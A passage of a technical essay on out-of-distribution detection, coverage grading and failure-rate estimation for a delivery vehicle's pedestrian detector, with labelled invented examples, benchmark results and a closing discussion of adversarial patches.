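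To apply the Mahalanobis distance to a classifier, developers usually compute one mean per class and take the smallest distance from the input to a class mean. This requires far less storage than nearest neighbours, but developers must estimate a covariance matrix, which has 131,328 separate entries for 512 features. The method also assumes that each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If day and night images of pedestrians form two clouds, their joint mean lies in the gap between them, and an input at that mean scores 0 although it resembles nothing in the training data. Scores rise with the number of features. A typical familiar input scores about 23 with 512 normally distributed features, so engineers cannot reuse one model's cut-off for another.

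### Estimated density

A density estimate handles clouds of any shape. A standard version places a small bump *K* on each of the *N* training examples and averages them:

*p̂*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *K*(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

A low density estimate means that few training examples lie near the input. The developer has to choose the width of the bump placed on each example. Bumps that are too narrow make every new input look unfamiliar, while bumps that are too wide hide real gaps in the data. The score that Christensen and colleagues use to derive an operating domain from recorded data is closely related to this estimate when its bumps barely overlap. They left neural-network detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector would need its own training, safety assurance and even operational design domain.

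Density depends on how engineers describe the input. Replacing brightness with its logarithm can change which of two images has the lower density, even though neither image has changed. The highest density can also lie where there are no examples. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, the density at the mean is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that at a typical example, yet typical examples lie about 32 standard deviations from the mean. A uniformly grey image could therefore have a higher density than any real photograph.

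### The model's own confidence

A classifier computes a raw score ℓ for each class and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*(*c*∣*x*) = exp(ℓ_*c*) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The unfamiliarity score is one minus the highest probability in the model's output. This is the usual baseline because it needs only the model's normal output.

A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the known classes, however unfamiliar the object is. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model with no category for dogs. Any class the model assigns to the dog will be wrong, and they warn that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. Low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the input is unfamiliar, since a half-hidden pedestrian may also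 produce it on a street that the training data cover well.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. With two classes, raw scores of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 88%, and so do 12 and 10. The energy score, log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), where ℓⱼ is the raw score for class j, keeps this level and is 2.1 in the first case and 12.1 in the second. Low values suggest an unfamiliar input.

### Disagreement between several models

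Developers can also train *M* models on the same task from different random starting points and measure how far their answers spread. If *p*ₘ(*x*) is the probability of a pedestrian according to model *m*, and *p̄*(*x*) is the average, then

*s*(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ (*p*ₘ(*x*) − *p̄*(*x*))²

If five models all output 0.5, the score is 0, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If they output 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the score is 0.128, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. We cannot distinguish these two cases from a single model's confidence.

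Five models cost about five times as much to train and run as one. They also learn from the same data, so they have the same gaps. If all five have learned to treat pale shapes as background, they may all miss a person standing in the snow. The benchmark results below come from detectors that use one trained model, so they don't show how well disagreement between models works.

### Turning a score into levels

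None of these scores has a natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, so engineers set cut-offs using held-out data that was not used to train the model or fit the detector. The held-out images should come from different days or routes than the training images. Otherwise, near-identical video frames in both sets will make the held-out scores too low, and ordinary new images will set off too many alarms.

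Let *n* be the number of held-out familiar inputs and ε the share of false alarms that the developers will accept. They sort the scores from most to least familiar and place the cut-off at number

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new input from the same source will then exceed the cut-off with a probability of at most ε. This is split conformal calibration, which Christensen and colleagues also use for their domain boundary. With 1,999 held-out images, a 5% limit puts the cut-off at the 1,900th score and a 0.5% limit puts it at the 1,990th. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 images.

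Suppose the vehicle's developers use both cut-offs. They classify an input as covered if its score is below the first cut-off, near out-of-distribution if it is between the two, and far out-of-distribution if it is above the second. They then test these classifications on new images from conditions they have already graded by counting. This requires images of snow and of rain at night, which the training data do not contain. The results here are invented.

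| Condition | Grade by counting | Below first cut-off | Between cut-offs | Above second cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C1 conditions | C1 | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Dusk, rain | C2 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Night, rain | C3 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Snow | C4 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The score cannot identify C2, because C2 depends on how frequently inputs occur. If any score above the first cut-off raises an alarm, the alarm still misses 60% of rain-at-night images and 20% of snow images, which it should catch.

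Developers should report missed and false alarms for each condition, and also calculate how many of each to expect in operation. With the shares from the previous section, and one image per encounter, 10,000 encounters include 9,800 in C1 or C2 conditions, 180 in rain at night and 20 in snow. The detector raises 530 alarms on the first group, 72 in rain at night and 16 in snow. Six out of seven alarms are therefore false, because familiar conditions are so much more common, and the vehicle's response to an alarm will usually be unnecessary.

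### How researchers rate detectors

One of the two numbers researchers usually report is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

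FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does use a cut-off. The benchmarks below count a familiar input as the positive case, so they set the cut-off to accept 95% of familiar inputs. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts, which is the missed-alarm rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the invented example it is 60% for rain at night and 20% for snow. An engineer who counts an alarm as the positive case would use FPR95 to mean the false-alarm rate of a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Anyone comparing suppliers' figures has to find out which definition each supplier uses.

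A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 90% misses about 43% of unfamiliar inputs when it may reject 5% of familiar ones (FPR95). If it may reject only 1% of familiar inputs, it misses about 70% of unfamiliar ones (FPR99). In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) recommend reporting FPR99 because rejecting 5% of good inputs is rarely acceptable in real applications. At that 5% rate, a vehicle that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

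### Benchmark results for near and far inputs

Krumpl and colleagues photographed about 3.1 million small objects in free fall through an industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four food-sorting tasks, such as telling 12 kinds of wheat apart, and then tested 22 detectors on objects from outside each task. Near inputs were other foods, and far inputs were things like glass and stones. A third group was ordinary photographs unrelated to sorting. These are the average results for five of the detectors.

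| Detector | Near, FPR95 | Far, FPR95 | Unrelated photographs, FPR95 | Near, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44% | 34% | 19% | 84% |
| Mahalanobis | 48% | 37% | 20% | 82% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 78% |
| Highest class probability | 69% | 61% | 57% | 80% |

GRAM, which looks at activations in several layers of the network, was the best of the 22. At the stricter FPR99, it still missed 55% of near inputs and 37% of far ones. These averages also obscure some strange failures. On the almond task, it accepted 93% of rye flakes, which is perhaps understandable, but also 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

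In the energy row, the detector missed unrelated photographs more often than it missed glass and stones, so its scores did not reliably reflect how unlike the training data an input was. Another of the 22 detectors, RankFeat, had an AUROC of only 36% on the photographs, so it usually rated them as more familiar than the food. Developers who want to turn a score into ordered levels therefore need to check the order on their own conditions, as in the snow and rain test above.

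For everyday photographs, the usual reference is ImageNet-1k, a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, sorts other image sets into near and far by how much they resemble ImageNet-1k. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three far ones, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on all five sets with EVA02-L, an accurate recent classifier, and reported the best detector for each set.

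| Image set | OpenOOD group | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not in the collection | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These figures are optimistic because the best detector differed from set to set, and developers have to choose one before they know which will perform best. Far sets were mostly easier, but Textures was harder than NINCO. This may be partly because the full Textures set includes some objects that belong to ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. The order also depends on the detector. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 61% on NINCO and 18% on Textures for a method that compares images with text.

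The last row of the table is a set that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from labeling mistakes in ImageNet. It contains 655 validation images that, on careful inspection, belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a fish, the Denison barb, labeled "electric ray". People had once accepted these images as members of a known class, so they are about as close to the known classes as unfamiliar images can be. The best detector on EVA02-L failed to flag 65% of them as unfamiliar.

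Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to words. The detector compares an image with the known class names and a list of other names, and raises an alarm if too much of the similarity is to the other names. When the other names came from a general dictionary, the FPR95 averaged 75% over eight models. It fell to 59% when a language model listed close relatives of each class, and to 14% when the list contained the correct names of the objects in the 655 images, which nobody could know in advance. Most of the remaining difficulty was therefore in knowing which names to list, and listing operating conditions is difficult for the same reason.

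How well a method works also depends heavily on the classifier. On the older ResNet50, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 66% on near sets for the highest class probability. One Mahalanobis variant had an AUROC of 49.7%, no better than guessing. With EVA02-L, however, a Mahalanobis variant that first rescales every feature vector to the same length was the best detector on several sets.

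All these benchmarks mostly test whether a detector flags new kinds of object, whereas C4 also includes new weather. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test counts degraded and restyled pictures of known objects as familiar, so a detector scores lower if it flags them. A delivery company that chooses a detector for its high benchmark score might therefore get one that doesn't flag snow.

### Does every new input lie outside the training data?

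The convex hull from the previous section is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, Σᵢ λᵢ*x*ᵢ, with weights λᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. A model is commonly said to interpolate on inputs inside the hull and extrapolate on inputs outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. If so, lying outside the hull cannot be a warning sign, because models often do well on test images that are all outside it.

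The geometry is easiest to see in a ball. In two dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of the area. In 100 dimensions, it contains more than 99% of the volume, so nearly every point is close to the edge and few have others on all sides. For points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about the number of examples *N* needed. As *d* grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if

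*N* > 2^(*d*/2) / *d*

and to 0 if *N* is smaller. At *d* = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion examples.

Even when images are compressed into features, most test images fall outside the hull of the training data unless very few features are kept. Balestriero and colleagues tested random subsets of the 512 features that a trained network computes for ImageNet images. With 10 features, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but this dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Data that vary in only a few ways can have the same problem, because their hull can have many more dimensions than the data do. For example, a one-dimensional curve that bends through 100 directions has a 100-dimensional hull.

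In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but disputes its relevance. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on small photographs, then compressed the 128 activations of the last hidden layer into between 2 and 16 numbers. Eight numbers were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull. This first reply is open to question because Balestriero and colleagues had shown that common compression methods can destroy information about the hull. When they reduced the corners of a many-dimensional cube to two dimensions, some appeared to lie among the others, although no corner of a cube is inside the hull of the rest.

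Bonnasse-Gahot's second reply is stronger. With activations compressed to 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could check whether being inside predicted a correct answer. It was an unreliable predictor. Distance to the nearest training example was a much better one, and it also worked on the uncompressed activations. The networks made more errors on inputs far from any training example, even inside the hull, and were usually right on inputs close to one, even outside it. The evidence comes from small networks and two simple data sets, and one weak combination of network and data only partly fit this pattern.

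Neither the five scores in this section nor the counts behind C1 to C4 use the hull. The objection rules out a two-way division into inside and outside, but not a graded measure of distance. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly finds that test images lie outside the hull, but only to a limited extent.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A second objection is that these detectors look for the wrong thing. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should catch a model's errors, and that unfamiliar inputs are only a stand-in for them. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs that it gets right. With Ω(*x*) as the correct answer,

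*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about one that closely resembles its training data, as with the traffic sign that a model failed to learn despite adequate examples.

To measure the mismatch, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which was easy in an experiment, where they knew the source of every image. They tested two network designs on 27 unfamiliar image sets. Some sets contained new kinds of object, some contained images that had been blurred, brightened or pixelated, and others contained images altered to fool the network. In at least half of the tests with new objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images. It also rejected many correct answers. At one level of added brightness,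 the model was still right about 80% of the time, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

The share of a model's errors that a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the delivery vehicle's model misses 1% of people in C1 and C2 conditions and 20% in the unfamiliar C3 and C4 conditions, which make up 2% of its encounters. In 10,000 encounters, it misses 98 people in the first group and 40 in the second. A perfect detector would raise 200 alarms and catch 40 of the 138 misses, or 29%. That share is far lower than in the experiments because so few of the vehicle's encounters are unfamiliar.

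Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the best at spotting unfamiliar images were not always the best at catching errors. They therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to choose cut-offs, follows this recommendation and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever their source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to aircraft that land by camera. One of the networks Guérin and colleagues used got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong. They found that leaving such images out when fitting one simple monitor raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

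The objection is right about monitors meant to stop individual errors. But judging a monitor by how many errors it catches requires correct answers, which developers are least likely to have for unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that catches 90% of errors in daylight may catch far fewer in snow, and nobody can tell without labelled snow images. Ferreira and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, therefore want monitors tested separately on every kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies. A score also has to do less for coverage grading than for error detection, because it only has to show where measured failure rates stop being good evidence.

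## Estimating failure rates at each level

Coverage levels are of little use unless a model's failure rate differs between them. In most experiments, failures become more common as inputs depart from the training data, but the rise is uneven and some departures do not increase failures. An assessor therefore has to measure the failure rate at each level rather than infer it from the order of the levels.

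### Does failure rise with distance?

Lohn's 2020 experiment with damaged ImageNet photographs tested five networks that were standard at the time (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50), without retraining them for damaged images. As he increased a Gaussian blur, their accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above guessing. All five were less accurate with many small, snow-like patches scattered over the picture than with one large patch that hid the same area. The two VGG networks were fairly stable when he brightened or darkened the images, while Inception did badly on those images but resisted noise. A failure rate therefore applies only to one model in one condition, and a company that replaces its model has to measure the rate again.

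Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a neural speech recogniser. Its word error rate was 3.10% on read news, compared with 5.03% for people, and 21.59% on real recordings from noisy places, compared with 11.84% for people. The recogniser's error rate was about seven times as high on the noisy recordings as on read news, while the human rate was a little more than twice as high. Lohn cautions that the training data may have included similar noise, so these results show that error varies a great deal between conditions but are only weak evidence that it rises with distance from the training data.

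Whether a blurred image is unfamiliar to a model depends on what the model has seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain the blur, noise and compression found in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged ImageNet photographs. They designed six more artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small unrelated ones, and tested 58 vision models. On average, the models were right about 60% of the time or more on the older distortions and much less often on the new ones. By one measure of distance between sets of image features, the new images were about 70 units from a large web collection and the older ones about 40. These results support the idea that coverage matters. However, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on the new distortions, so poor coverage does not always make a model worse than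 a person.

Smooth curves in such experiments can be misleading. Li and colleagues chose distortion strengths that would make accuracy decline gradually. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, adjusted theirs by trial and error until a digit classifier's accuracy fell in a straight line. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the shape of the curve reflects the researchers' choices, so it cannot show how error generally grows with distance.

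### Rare combinations of familiar things

C3 assumes that a model can know two things separately and still have trouble when they appear together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They counted how often pairs of words occurred together in the captions of 400 million training images. They then compared that with how often the pair would occur by chance, using pointwise mutual information:

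PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) )

In the invented detector's training data, dusk and rain each make up 13% of examples. If they were independent, they would occur together in 1.69% of examples, but they do in only 1%, so their PMI is about −0.52 in natural logarithms. Rain and night never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity. Unlike a plain count of pairs, PMI corrects for how common each condition is on its own.

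Qu and Xie generated images of 200,000 pairs, each with an object that CLIP had to name and a second thing beside it. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pair's PMI. It was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. A much larger model had almost the same gap. When they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, the correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points.

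Training on such edited photographs reduced that gap to 1 point on new photographs edited in the same way, but made little difference on the generated images. Similarly, a company that adds rain to its night images with an editing program could get a better score on edited rain but little improvement in real rain. The effect also carried over to LLaVA, which answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process them. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that, in image search, the frequency of objects in the training data predicts how well CLIP handles new combinations of them.

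All this is good evidence for treating C3 as a separate level. It is weaker evidence for how high the failure rate should be, since a 14-point gap in naming objects does not translate into a rate of missed pedestrians.

### Shifts that do little harm

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 kinds and strengths of image damage. Their main comparison uses nine of the models. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, between 64% and 90% of the mild kinds of damage lowered a model's score by at most one percentage point. A few kinds of damage did much more harm. Mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for severe darkening. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points,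 and the worst resampling by up to 34.

These results are evidence against judging distance by eye. They are less of a problem for grading by coverage, because upside-down photographs are presumably much rarer in training data than dark ones. That explanation is a guess, since Saxena and colleagues did not count either kind. Glass blur also sometimes did more harm at low strength than at high strength, which no scale based on strength alone would predict.

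The smallest differences deserve some caution. The MMBench sample had 869 questions, so one percentage point is about nine answers. Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so the damage is repeatable, but another sample of questions could give a slightly different result.

They also ran the models without images. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder reasoning questions that models can partly answer from the text. On MMMU-Pro, one small model did slightly better on average with damaged images than with clean ones. A test that a model can pass without the images will understate the harm of poor images. For the delivery vehicle, a test in which every picture contains a pedestrian would have this fault, because a detector that always reported a pedestrian would pass it.

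Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild image damage could raise the share of correct answers while making the models' confidence less trustworthy. Some of the gain came from unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. They chose questions that react to damage, so their figures do not apply to ordinary images. Still, an assessor can count separately how many pedestrians the detector newly misses in a new condition and how many it newly detects.

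Natural shifts vary just as much. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied 14 of them, using models that make predictions from tables of data, including hospital and census records. Accuracy rose under two shifts, by as much as 9.4 points, and fell under the other 12, by between 1.5 and 83.5 points. They call seven of the 14 benign because any loss was below about 4.8 points, the smallest they could reliably distinguish from chance with their sample. That threshold is reasonable for their purpose but far too lenient for a pedestrian detector, where a loss of 4.5 points would mean missing 45 more people in every 1,000 encounters.

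### Adding up failures over the levels

Let *N* be the number of encounters in a year, *Q*(*k*) the share of them at level *k*, and *r*(*k*) the conditional failure rate at that level. The expected number of failures is

*F* = *N* · Σₖ *Q*(*k*) *r*(*k*)

Suppose the delivery company expects one million encounters a year and has tested its detector separately at each level. It made special trips to film rain at night and snow for the C3 and C4 tests. The results are invented and replace the rougher miss rates in earlier examples.

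| Level | Encounters a year | Misses in tests | Measured miss rate | Expected misses a year | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 900,000 | 3 in 30,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 0.026% |
| C2 | 80,000 | 3 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 80 | 0.26% |
| C3 | 18,000 | 3 in 300 | 1% | 180 | 2.6% |
| C4 | 2,000 | 3 in 30 | 10% | 200 | 24% |

C5 has no row because the number of attacks depends on what attackers decide to do.

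The expected total is 550 misses a year. Snow accounts for 0.2% of encounters and 36% of the misses. The pooled miss rate, 12 in 33,330, would give only 360 misses a year because the tests contain too little of C3 and C4.

Errors in exposure also affect the total. If snow turned out to be 0.4% of encounters instead of 0.2%, the company should expect about 200 more misses, even with a perfect estimate of the miss rate. A small sample, such as the earlier pilot of 500 encounters, cannot distinguish these two shares.

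### How much a test result can prove

The last column of the table gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on each miss rate. With *m* tests and *x* misses, it is the rate *u* at which *x* or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(*m*, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)^(*m*−*i*) = 0.05

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *m*. All four levels had three misses, so the bounds differ only because of the number of tests. If every rate were at its bound, the company should expect about 1,380 misses a year instead of 550. That is a pessimistic case, since all four estimates are unlikely to be so far off in the same direction.

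With no misses, the equation reduces to (1 − *u*)ᵐ = 0.05, and *u* is roughly 3/*m*. Even if the system missed nothing in 30 snow tests, its miss rate could still be almost 10%. The company would need 299 tests without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. At 2,000 encounters in snow a year, the vehicles would need 15 years to reach 30,000. Direct testing in rare conditions therefore cannot show that failure rates are as low as safety standards require for critical functions.

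The bounds also assume that the tests are independent and resemble operating conditions. Thirty encounters from three snowfalls provide less information than thirty from different days, because heavy snow may affect every encounter that afternoon in the same way. If *b* tests come from each snowfall and their results have a correlation ρ, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ. With ten tests per snowfall and a correlation of 0.3, the 30 tests count as about eight. If none of them is a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 31%.

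More tests help most where both the uncertainty and the contribution to the total are large. The expected number of misses in snow has a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of about 110 a year. Another 300 snow tests would reduce this to about 33, if the measured rate stayed near 10%. For C1 the standard error is about 52, and 300 more tests would hardly change it. A company that collects more data on its usual routes will mostly add C1 tests.

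### Reweighting tests for covariate shift

When a condition is present in the test data but too rare, an assessor can give its results more weight instead of collecting new ones. Let *w*ᵢ be the density ratio for test *i*, and let *L*ᵢ be 1 if the detector missed the person and 0 otherwise. The reweighted miss rate is

*r̂* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

If 10,000 tests are drawn in the same proportions as the training data, 9,900 are C1 and 100 are rain at dusk, the only C2 condition. Among encounters at these two levels, 91.8% are C1 and 8.2% are C2. Each C1 test therefore gets a weight of about 0.93 and each C2 test about 8.16, so a miss in rain at dusk counts almost nine times as much as a miss in C1.

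The cost is that a few tests now decide much of the answer. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would give about the same precision:

*n*_eff = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²

For the detector this is about 6,590. A separate weight for each condition, instead of one for each level, reduces it to about 6,400.

Even 6,590 is too high here, because the formula assumes that the miss rate is unrelated to the weights. In the table above, the detector's miss rate is ten times as high in C2 as in C1, and the C2 tests have the large weights. With those rates, the 10,000 tests are only as informative as about 2,300 drawn directly from operation. There is a 90% chance that the 100 tests in rain at dusk contain no misses, in which case the reweighted rate will be too low. The company would do better to run a few thousand tests in rain at dusk.

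As with training, reweighting can't make up for missing examples, so even a perfect estimate would account for only the 170 misses expected at C1 and C2, leaving out the other 380 at C3 and C4. Handling inputs outside the training support is a separate research problem. *Contextures* (2025), a work on how models learn representations, calls it domain generalization and describes generalizing under shift as extremely hard in theory and practice, even when the correct answers stay the same.

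### Estimating shift from detector alarms

The sum needs current exposure figures, and conditions can change after a system enters service. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate how often shift occurs from the alarms of an out-of-distribution detector. They arrange the outcomes as a binary tree. At the first branch an input is either familiar or shifted, and at the next the model is either right or wrong. If *p* is the share of shifted inputs, then

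accuracy = (1 − *p*) · accuracy on familiar inputs + *p* · accuracy on shifted inputs

This is the earlier sum with two levels and successes in place of failures. The developers measure the two accuracies in advance on labelled images, and only *p* changes during operation.

The share of alarms is a poor estimate of *p* because detectors make mistakes. If the detector catches a share *d* of shifted inputs and raises false alarms on a share *f* of familiar ones, the overall alarm rate is *t* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

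*p* = (*t* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The out-of-distribution detector from the previous section caught 44% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flagged 5.4% of familiar ones. Overall, it flagged 6.2% of images, about three times the true share of unfamiliar images, which was 2%. Correcting for its misses and false alarms recovers the true share.

However, the estimate assumes that *d* and *f* stay constant. The vehicle's detector raises false alarms on 5% of C1 images but 10% of C2 images. If rain at dusk grew from 8% to 16% of encounters and C1's share fell by the same amount, the estimate would rise from 2% to 3% even though rain at night and snow had not become more common. Short records also give noisy estimates. Over 1,000 independent images, the standard error would be about two percentage points, as large as the share being estimated.

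Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of images from five data sets. Accuracy was much lower on the shifted images.

| Data set | Accuracy on familiar test images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, new locations | 91% | 31% |
| NICO++, everyday objects in new settings | 94% | 24–27% |
| Office-31, new cameras | 39% | 5% |
| Office-Home, new styles of picture | 40% | 11–30% |
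| Polyps in the bowel, new hospitals | 87% | 33–74% |

The estimated accuracy was usually within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. When shifted images were common, the error was much smaller than if accuracy on familiar images was assumed to still apply, often by a factor of ten or more. When shifted images were rare, the method usually did no better than that assumption. Each simulated batch contained either only familiar images or only shifted ones, which made estimation easier, and errors were much larger when batches were mixed.

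The delivery company is dealing with a rare shift. With reasonably good detectors, the estimated share of shifted inputs was typically within 10 percentage points of the true share. That is useful when the share could be anywhere from zero to 100%, but too imprecise for the vehicle, whose share is 2%. For snow, weather records are probably still the better guide.

The tree can also include costs. In an example with polyps, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assigned $635 to a correct detection by the model, $6,735 to a failed one, and $1,925 to always relying on a clinician. These amounts were illustrative, though based largely on US medical costs. Without an out-of-distribution detector, the system cost more than the clinician once shifted images exceeded about 40% of the total. With a detector that called in the clinician, it cost more only above about 90%. The tree clearly underestimated the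 cost of the system without a detector when shifts were frequent.

The main weakness is that one branch has to represent every kind of shifted input. In the polyp data, accuracy was 74% on images from one new source and 33% on those from another. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest dividing the branch into bands of expected accuracy, which is similar to using separate C3 and C4 levels. Suppose the vehicle's unfamiliar encounters stay at 2% of the total in a hard winter, but snow rises from 0.2% to 1.2% and rain at night falls from 1.8% to 0.8%. A tree with a single branch would still predict 380 misses a year from unfamiliar inputs, while one with separate rates for C3 and C4 would predict 1,280.

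## Where adversarial inputs belong on the scale

The yearly total of expected misses left out C5, the level for inputs that someone has chosen to make the system fail. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European defence guideline, borrows a definition from an ISO technical report: an extremely small change to the input of a neural network produces a large and wrong change in its output. In the usual formula, an attacker starts from an image *x* with correct answer *y* and looks for the change δ that solves

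max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with no colour value changed by more than ε

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Attackers in the physical world more often print a patch. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it covers only a small part of the scene.

### The case for a fifth level

Lohn's 2020 paper supports putting attacks at the top of the scale. Lohn describes the study of adversarial examples as in effect a subset of the study of out-of-distribution robustness, in which the unfamiliar input comes from an intentional attack. A common defence follows the same logic by adding attacked images to the training set, which broadens the training distribution until it includes such images.

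Failure rates are another reason to put adversarial inputs at the top of the scale. In physical tests reported in *AdvSerial* (2026), a pedestrian detector found people 100% of the time when they carried no patch. With a patch designed to hide them, the detection rate was 36% for people walking and 8% for people sneaking. Those miss rates of 64% and 92% would fit above C4, where the delivery vehicle's invented miss rates reach 10%. A single list is also easy to use, because staff have only one scale to learn.

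### A patch in a well-covered scene

Suppose a person wearing a small printed pattern crosses a street in front of the vehicle on a dry day. The detector's training data cover dry streets in daylight better than any other condition, so counting gives C1. A distance score may well give the same grade, because nearly all of the picture is ordinary. But the detector may miss the person almost every time. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a detector found a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the pedestrian held blank paper, but missed the pedestrian completely when the paper carried an adversarial patch.

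That pedestrian stood still and faced the camera. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) warns that studies often present isolated successes, which hide how poorly patches can work elsewhere. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested patches more systematically, photographing 30 kinds at several distances, angles and light levels. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises when a detector finds people and falls when it makes false detections. It rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, and the attacks also weakened in brighter light. A slow vehicle might therefore detect the person from farther away and stop in time, provided its software retains the detection.

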